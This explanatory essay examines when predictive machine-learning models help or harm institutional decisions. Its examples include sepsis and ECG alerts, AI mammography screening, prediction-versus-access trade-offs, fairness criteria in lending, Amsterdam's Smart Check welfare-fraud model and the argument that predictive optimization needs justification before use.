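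*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 6,217 patients with sepsis treated before or after two emergency departments in San Diego began sending alerts to nurses. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points and that the share of patients who got the full recommended care rose by 5 points. If the extra care were the only cause, it would have had to lower the risk of death by 38 points for each patient who got it (1.9/0.05). That is implausibly large, so either the alerts also helped in other ways, such as by speeding up treatment, or something else improved at the same time. The researchers adjusted for the mix of patients, the season and existing trends, but no adjustment can rule out that something else improved.

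A randomised trial of a different alert offers stronger evidence that machine learning can save lives. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) tested a model that reads electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and warns doctors about patients at high risk of dying. Among the trial's 15,965 patients, 3.6% of the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the control group, a difference that was barely statistically significant. High-risk patients in the alert group also got more intensive care, so the alert seems to have worked by changing treatment, which was possible because the hospitals could provide that care.

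### AI in breast screening

Breast screening is a favourable setting for prediction because a biopsy can check a suspicious image and doctors know how to treat the cancers they find. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each X-ray. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

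| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, because they tend to be more dangerous. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) overstates this result by presenting the 12% as an established reduction. The trial was designed to show that AI didn't raise the rate by more than 20%, and it did show that. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI also cut radiologists' reading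 work by 44%.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% in the share of cancers found at screening may also partly reflect extra detection rather than fewer interval cancers. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings, so the AI group had 65 more in total. Randomisation should have made the groups nearly equal, so apart from chance, the likely explanation is that AI found cancers that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for more than two years, or for good. If screening had found 65 such cancers in the control group, its share would have risen from 73.8% to 77.9% without preventing any interval cancers. Finding some of these cancers early may save lives, while finding others may lead to unnecessary treatment. Later screening rounds will help show which is more common.

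The trial isolates the software's effect better than the Georgia State trial did, because the AI group got no extra radiologists. But it can't separate the benefit of sorting images from the benefit of marking them. Results differed in studies that used AI in other ways. In another trial, one radiologist with AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists without it. In Korea, where one radiologist reads each image, adding AI increased detection by 13.8%.

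### Better predictions or more places

An institution with money to spend can improve its model or help more people. Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, proposed comparing the two with a prediction-access ratio:

PAR = gain from a small expansion of access / gain from a small improvement in prediction

If expanding access does three times as much good as improving the predictor, it is the better use of money unless it costs more than three times as much. In Perdomo's simplest model, the ratio of these two gains is γ/α, where α is the share of people who get help and γ² is the share of the variation in their benefit that the predictor explains. A predictor that explains only 4% of the variation has γ = 0.2, so if there are places for 2% of people, the ratio is 0.2/0.02 = 10.

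Perdomo's model aims for the largest total benefit. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, adapted the ratio to agencies that want to find the people in most trouble. Let V(α, R²) be the share of the worst-off group that the agency finds when it screens a share α of the population with a model that explains a share R² of the variation in outcomes. For steps of size Δα and ΔR²,

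PAR = [V(α + Δα, R²) − V(α, R²)] / [V(α, R² + ΔR²) − V(α, R²)]

They tested the idea on German records of 274,515 jobseekers. About 15% of the jobseekers' spells of unemployment lasted more than a year. Their model predicted the length of each spell with an R² of 0.15, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. Interviewing the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells would have reached 28% of the long-term unemployed, and interviewing 25% would have reached 56%.

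The trade-off is easiest to work through in the theoretical version, where outcomes and prediction errors follow normal distributions. The table shows the formula's results for 1,000 jobseekers, of whom 150 will be unemployed the longest.

| | Interviews | R² | Long-term unemployed found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 150 | 0.15 | 48 |
| More interviews | 250 | 0.15 | 70 |
| Better model | 150 | 0.25 | 58 |

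The extra interviews find about 22 more people and the better model about 9.5 more, a ratio of 2.3. If 100 interviews cost $10,000, the better model is the better choice only if it costs less than about $4,300. However, an agency pays for most of a model once and can use it for everyone. For 100,000 jobseekers, the extra interviews would cost $1 million, and the better model would be worth buying for less than about $430,000.

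Better prediction is worth more when an agency has no predictive model. If it had been choosing people for interview at random, raising R² from 0 to 0.10 would find 20 more of the long-term unemployed, while another 100 interviews would find 15 more. Better prediction also becomes more valuable when the model is already nearly perfect and the agency has just enough places for everyone in the worst-off group, because each remaining error then takes a place from someone in that group. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues proved that, between these extremes, a small expansion of access helps at least as much as an equal increase in R² if R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and there are no more places than people in that group.

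A more complicated model may not be much more accurate. On the German data, a decision tree small enough to print on one sheet of paper found only 1% to 8% fewer of the worst-off than the main model. Caseworkers could also see how the tree produced each prediction.

These comparisons count the people an agency finds and assume that it can help them. They also treat an unnecessary interview as harmless, apart from its cost. Perdomo warns that the results don't apply to interventions that can hurt people, such as invasive medical tests. Better predictions would also spare people whom such an intervention would leave worse off, while adding places could harm more people.

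## Whether transparent or fair models repair the gaps, and when not to use prediction at all

A welfare-fraud investigation is an intervention that can hurt people. In Amsterdam, investigators can ask applicants for bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes. Institutions that want to use a model for such decisions often promise that it will be understandable or treat groups equally. Lipton said in 2019 that neither transparent nor fair algorithms directly address where the data come from or how automated decisions affect people, and asked when machine learning should be "off the table altogether".

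### What a readable model can show

"Interpretable" has several meanings, which Lipton tried to separate in 2016. A model may be simple enough for a person to work through by hand, or each of its parts may have a plain meaning, such as a weight for age. Developers may also leave the model opaque and explain its predictions afterwards.

With a readable model, an expert can spot a rule they know to be wrong. The pneumonia team caught the asthma pattern this way, and ordinary testing would have missed it.

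Rotterdam may have missed a similar chance to find a problem in its welfare-fraud model. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the model ranked people partly by their clothing and fluency in Dutch. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have identified the model's bias against migrant mothers before using it, by examining its categories in light of the history of Dutch welfare. As with asthma, spotting the problem requires knowledge from outside the model.

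A readable weight still isn't a causal effect. Lipton's example is that vaccination can seem to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on which other features the model includes. Some invented numbers show how:

| People who catch flu | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Younger | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| All | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

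A model that predicts flu without using age gives vaccination a positive weight, because most vaccinated people are old and old people are more likely to get flu, but adding age makes the weight negative. Anyone can read both models, and both fit the data as well as their features allow. The second is right about the vaccine only if nothing else that affects flu, such as a weak immune system, differs between people who get vaccinated and those who don't, and the weights can't show whether that is true.

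The weights also can't show that a label is bad. Suppose a readable model gives lower scores to patients who live far from a clinic. If the label is spending, the weight is correct, since those patients do cost less. An advantage of readable models is that an expert who expected a measure of need might find this weight odd and question it. But the researchers who exposed the racial bias in the health-cost tool did so by comparing its scores with patients' later health records. For that purpose, access to the data was more useful than seeing the model's weights.

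Explanations produced after a model is trained are a weaker safeguard. For an image model, developers may highlight the pixels that would most change the output, but Lipton warns that altering a single pixel can greatly change which pixels are highlighted. If developers train a second model to imitate people's explanations, its text may sound plausible without describing how the first model works. Lipton compares this to admissions offices that cited "leadership" or "originality" to explain decisions that were really based on racial or gender discrimination.

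Lipton points out that insisting on a readable model can also do harm, because it may win doctors' trust now but prevent better care later. The loss from using a simpler model is sometimes small, though. Wang and colleagues note that the credit-scoring company FICO kept simpler regression models after finding that complex ones did only slightly better.

### Equal errors about the wrong label

Fairness constraints require a model to treat groups alike by some statistical measure. Demographic parity means selecting the same share of each group. Equal opportunity means selecting the same share of the people in each group who have the favourable outcome, such as repaying a loan. A stricter version also requires the same false positive rate in each group.

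Measures of error depend on the label. Suppose a hospital has two groups of 1,000 patients, each with 200 high-need patients. All 200 in group A have high costs, but only 100 in group B do, because the other 100 get too little care. The hospital's model predicts which patients will have high costs.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in high need | 200 | 200 |
| Patients with high costs | 200 | 100 |
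| Share of high-cost patients flagged | 80% | 80% |
| Share of other patients flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Share of high-need patients flagged | 80% | 45% |

An auditor who uses the cost label will find equal error rates. But group B has 200 high-need patients, and only 100 of them have high costs. The model flags 80 of those 100. If it can't tell the other 100 from healthy patients, it flags only 10 of them, which makes 90 of the 200 in total.

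Demographic parity doesn't use the label, so it gives group B some protection against a bad one. The model flags 240 people in group A and 170 in group B, so parity would add 70 places for group B. But parity wouldn't correct the ranking, so the hospital would still have to find the right people for those places. If it chose at random among the unflagged, only about 9 of the 70 places would go to patients in high need.

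Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* describes a report that Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology wrote for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Weerts concluded that fairness methods can measure how many more men than women a hiring algorithm selects, but can't determine whether the difference is justified or how it affects the women who aren't selected. Weerts also objected that a developer can equalise selection in countless ways, many of which have nothing to do with the reason for wanting equality.

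### When equal lending does harm

A rule can also equalise today's decisions and leave a group worse off later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled how lending changes borrowers' credit scores. Let π(x) be the share of a group with score x, τ(x) the chance that the bank lends to them, and Δ(x) the average change in score for those who borrow. The group's average score changes by

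Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. Borrowing then raises a person's score on average if they have more than a two-in-three chance of repaying. The bank earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default, so it profits on average only if the chance of repayment is above 80%.

Group A has 100 people. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 30% chance. In group B, 60% have a 90% chance and the rest have a 30% chance. Left alone, the bank lends to 20% of group A and 60% of group B. The table shows what happens to group A as the bank lends to more of its members, starting with the safest borrowers.

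| Share of group A with loans | Average change in score | Bank's profit from group A |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +7 | $1,000 |
| 40% | +8 | $0 |
| 60% | −3 | −$5,000 |

Now suppose the law requires demographic parity. If group B has 900 people, the bank earns the most by lending to 60% of both groups, because it won't give up good customers in group B to avoid losses in the much smaller group A. Group A's average score falls. If group B has only 300 people, the bank earns the most by lending to 40% of both groups, and group A does slightly better than it would have without the rule.

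Liu and colleagues proved, in a model of bank lending, that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can raise a group's average credit score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Neither criterion is always better. Equal opportunity sometimes avoids harm that parity would cause, but it can also make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no fairness rule. In their model, a bank that maximises profit never lowers the group's average score, provided the chance of repayment it requires is higher than the chance at which borrowers' scores rise on average.

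The model also supports a good argument for fairness rules. If the bank underestimates how reliably group A repays, it lends the group too little, and a fairness rule is more likely to help. The model also assumes that being refused a loan does no harm, which favours the cautious bank.

Liu and colleagues suggest raising the disadvantaged group's scores as much as possible within a limit on lost profit. In the example, the bank would lend to 40% of group A at a cost of $1,000. But the bank would need to know Δ(x), the effect of a loan on a borrower, which a score that predicts default doesn't provide. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) notes that the credit score is itself a proxy for financial well-being.

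Later researchers tried to build the long-term effect into training. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a method that limits the probability of an unfair long-term result, as long as the world hasn't changed since the developers collected the data. Developers have to wait years to measure a long-term effect, so this condition is least plausible for the effects the method is meant to control. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner treat delayed impact as a case of performative prediction, because the lending rule changes the population the bank will later assess.

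### Amsterdam's fair and explainable model

Amsterdam tried to make Smart Check, its model for deciding which welfare applications needed investigation, both transparent and fair. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it did investigate. It promised that the algorithm would show which data had led to each result. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a readable model with 15 features, none of which referred explicitly to gender or ethnicity.

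The first version was biased by some measures. "Wrongly" here means that the application didn't warrant investigation, according to the city's labels.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who didn't warrant investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

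The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. This conflict has a mathematical cause. Let p be the share of a group that warrants investigation, t the share of those people whom the model flags, and d the share of flags that are wrong. Then

false-positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [d/(1 − d)] × t

The table's figures imply that p was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. Even if t and d had been equal for both groups, non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would have been about 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as their Dutch counterparts. A more accurate model could reduce several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the problem when it says that reducing one kind of bias always increases another. But no imperfect model that flags anyone correctly can equalise all these rates when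 p differs between groups.

The city chose to equalise the second row and gave different weights to Western and non-Western applicants in the training data. In tests, this removed most of the gap. But in a live pilot in 2023, the bias reversed, and the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model led to more investigations, but they found problems barely more often than before. The city later abandoned the project.

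Neither remedy addressed the label or the change in population. The city admitted that its labels, which came from past investigations, were open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labeled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of the people on benefits. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse Reports found no simple explanation for the reversed bias. Some of the reversal may have been due to chance, since the pilot was short.

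Amsterdam's experience doesn't show that every such model must fail, and the audits helped the city notice the failure and stop. Weerts thinks governments could use such algorithms properly in some cases, but doubts that this is the most efficient use of money, given the cost of experts and upkeep. Preventing fraud in the first place might be better.

### The case against predictive optimization

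Wang and colleagues go further and argue that predictive optimization is illegitimate by default. They use the term for systems that predict an individual's future outcome with machine learning and then use the prediction to make a decision about that person.

A college meets the definition if it uses machine learning to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions. A college that admits everyone above a test score doesn't meet it, because it uses no machine learning. A college that trains a model to copy its admissions officers doesn't meet it either, because the model doesn't predict a future outcome.

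The researchers reviewed 387 items and found 47 possible applications. They chose eight for close study because the decisions were serious, the tools were widespread and still in use, and enough documentation existed.

| System | What it predicts | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Rearrest or a missed court date | Release or bail before trial |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Foster care or repeated referrals | Whether to investigate a family |
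| HireVue | Success in a job | Whom to interview or hire |
| EAB Navigate | Staying in college or graduating | Whom to support |
| Upstart | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| Facebook's suicide tool | High risk of suicide | Whether to request a welfare check |
| Optum ImpactPro | Health costs | Who gets extra care |
| Velogica | Death or a lapsed policy | Whether to insure, and at what price |

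They checked each system for seven faults. Four also appear in the hospital manager's case: good predictions may not lead to good decisions, the target may differ from the goal, the population may change, and people may game the score. The other three are that social outcomes are hard to predict, that error rates differ between groups, and that people can't effectively challenge the result.

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) provides strong evidence of the limits of prediction. The researchers gave 160 teams data on 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, mostly collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and eviction. The best models had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four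 outcomes. At 0.05, the typical error is 2.5% smaller than from predicting the average for everyone. A model with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries.

Salganik and colleagues caution that their study covered only one dataset and six outcomes. Weak predictions can be useful for allocating help, as with the German jobseekers, but they are much harder to defend as a reason to jail someone.

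In discussing how people challenge decisions, Wang and colleagues cite a glitch in the Allegheny tool that gave some families the wrong risk scores. The families couldn't correct the scores because they didn't know about them. In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of fraud, and the cabinet resigned. A working appeals process needs staff to explain the model, check the data and reconsider decisions, which reduces the savings that developers promise.

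A thought experiment illustrates the objections together. The fictional state of West Dakota drops its minimum driving age and instead licenses anyone who passes a driving test and has a low predicted risk of an accident. It expects 15% fewer accidents among teenage drivers, even with 10% more of them on the road, which would mean about 23% fewer accidents per teenage driver.

Accidents do fall at first. But neighbourhood and wealth predict accidents, so the system favours richer teenagers, and some families move house to improve their scores. The developers had used speeding violations as a proxy and had no data on drivers under 16, so the model performs worse than they expected. Teenagers who pass think they are safe and take more risks. Those who fail face bullying and can't find out why they failed, and parents can't plan when to buy a car.

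The story makes the harms easy to imagine, but it doesn't show how likely or how large they would be. An age limit is also a crude prediction, since it keeps careful 15-year-olds off the road and lets reckless 16-year-olds drive. Its advantage is that people know the rule years ahead and can see that it applies to everyone.

### From recurring faults to a presumption

Wang and colleagues argue that a decision-making system must at least meet its stated goals of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, because the public accepted it on that basis. They found concrete or partial evidence of all seven faults in all eight systems. Since the faults arise from steps common to all such systems, they expect new systems to have them too. Developers should therefore have to justify a system before using it, instead of critics having to prove harm each time.

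The full table makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is. The eight systems aren't a random sample of the 47, and the table records faults but not benefits. All seven entries for Velogica rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, which can mean evidence about a similar product or the researchers' own reasoning. The researchers reply that such entries often reflect a developer's secrecy, which is a fair reason to demand more information but doesn't show that the product fails.

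A tool can also have faults without failing. Health costs are a biased proxy for need, yet the patients with the highest predicted costs had about three and a half times as many chronic conditions as a random group of the same size would have. The tool was worse than it should have been, but it could still have been better than what a hospital did before, and counting its faults can't show whether it was.

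The claim that technical changes can't remove the faults depends partly on how predictive optimization is defined. Wang and colleagues recommend testing decisions with causal methods, using simpler models and adding institutional oversight, but they say each change moves a system slightly away from predictive optimization. A developer who made all of these changes might satisfy the critics because the system would no longer count as predictive optimization.

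A better reason to place the burden of proof on developers and agencies is that they have the data, choose the target and can run a trial. A defendant can do none of this and can't take their case to a competing court. This argument is strongest for systems that impose burdens, and Wang and colleagues accept that the required justification varies. They find a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday much less objectionable, even though it meets the definition.

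Evidence of benefit can also rebut the presumption. A hospital could cite the randomised trial of the electrocardiogram alert, for example, even if it couldn't show that the model was free of all seven faults. The drawback of requiring such evidence is that patients who would have benefited from the alert go without it while the trial runs.

### Compared with rules and human judgement

An institution that rejects a model still needs another way to make decisions. Wang and colleagues describe Johnson and Zhang's case against ordinary bureaucratic rules. Officials begin with a vague goal, such as helping "deserving" families, then pick attributes that seem relevant and turn them into yes-or-no categories. Interest groups can get their own category added, and officials rarely test whether the rule achieves its goal. A statistical model has an explicit target and can use finer distinctions.

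Wang and colleagues answer that institutions can test rules too, and that well-designed formulas simple enough to use by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning. Fixed rules can also reflect values other than risk, as when health workers got COVID-19 vaccines early. Because American states mostly set the vaccination order by categories such as age and occupation, people could argue about the order and estimate when their turn would come. But the order also relied on prediction, since states put older people first largely because they were more likely to die.

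Automating fixed rules can go badly wrong even without machine learning. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes software for assessing who needed a carer. The software had a field for foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for a person whose foot had been amputated. In Britain, flawed software led to hundreds of postmasters being convicted of theft or fraud.

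Human judgement has many of the same faults. The New York bail study found that judges released many defendants who were very likely to miss court, and Amsterdam's caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men. Defenders of prediction add that a model can be tested for bias on thousands of past cases, which is impossible with a judge's intuition. But this works only if outsiders get access; Lighthouse Reports could audit Smart Check because Amsterdam disclosed the code and ran the journalists' tests on its own data.

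The textbook chapter argues against comparing a model with a lone human decision-maker. Bureaucracies usually make decisions about credit, jobs and benefits, and they often require officials to give reasons and hear challenges because people are biased and hard to understand. A model that replaces this process may remove those protections, even if it is more accurate than any one official. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes*, likewise argue that a prediction used to allocate social goods must give people a reason they can broadly accept as a plausible basis for action.

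### What to ask before deployment

Wang and colleagues turned their objections into 27 questions for developers and campaigners. *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)* recommends the questions for challenging a system and for finding its faults early. Salganik and colleagues also want policymakers to ask whether a complex model beats a simple one or an expert, and whether any improvement is worth its cost. The table lists critics' main concerns beside the comparisons that a defender of prediction would want.

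| | A critic would ask | A defender would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What shows that acting on the prediction helps? | What shows that current decisions help? |
| Target | Whose needs or conduct does the label misrepresent? | Do staff now rely on something worse? |
| Accuracy | How accurate is the model here, on recent cases? | How accurate are staff or fixed rules on the same cases? |
| Groups | Who bears the errors, and who chose the fairness measure? | Who bears the errors now? |
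| Appeals | Can people see the data and get a decision changed? | Can they do so under the present system? |
| Alternatives | Would reminders, more places or a partial lottery work better? | Who is harmed while the institution waits? |

A trial comparing the model with current practice could answer both sides' questions about the effects of using it. The disagreement matters most when a trial isn't possible, as may be the case with jail or the removal of a child. A defender might then accept a model that seems better than a poor existing system, while Wang and colleagues would not allow its use until its developers had answered the objections. Their rule is safer when an authority people can't avoid imposes a severe burden, provided the institution also examines the decisions it already makes. A small pilot with a comparison group is a reasonable way to begin if the model is used to offer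 help that people can decline.
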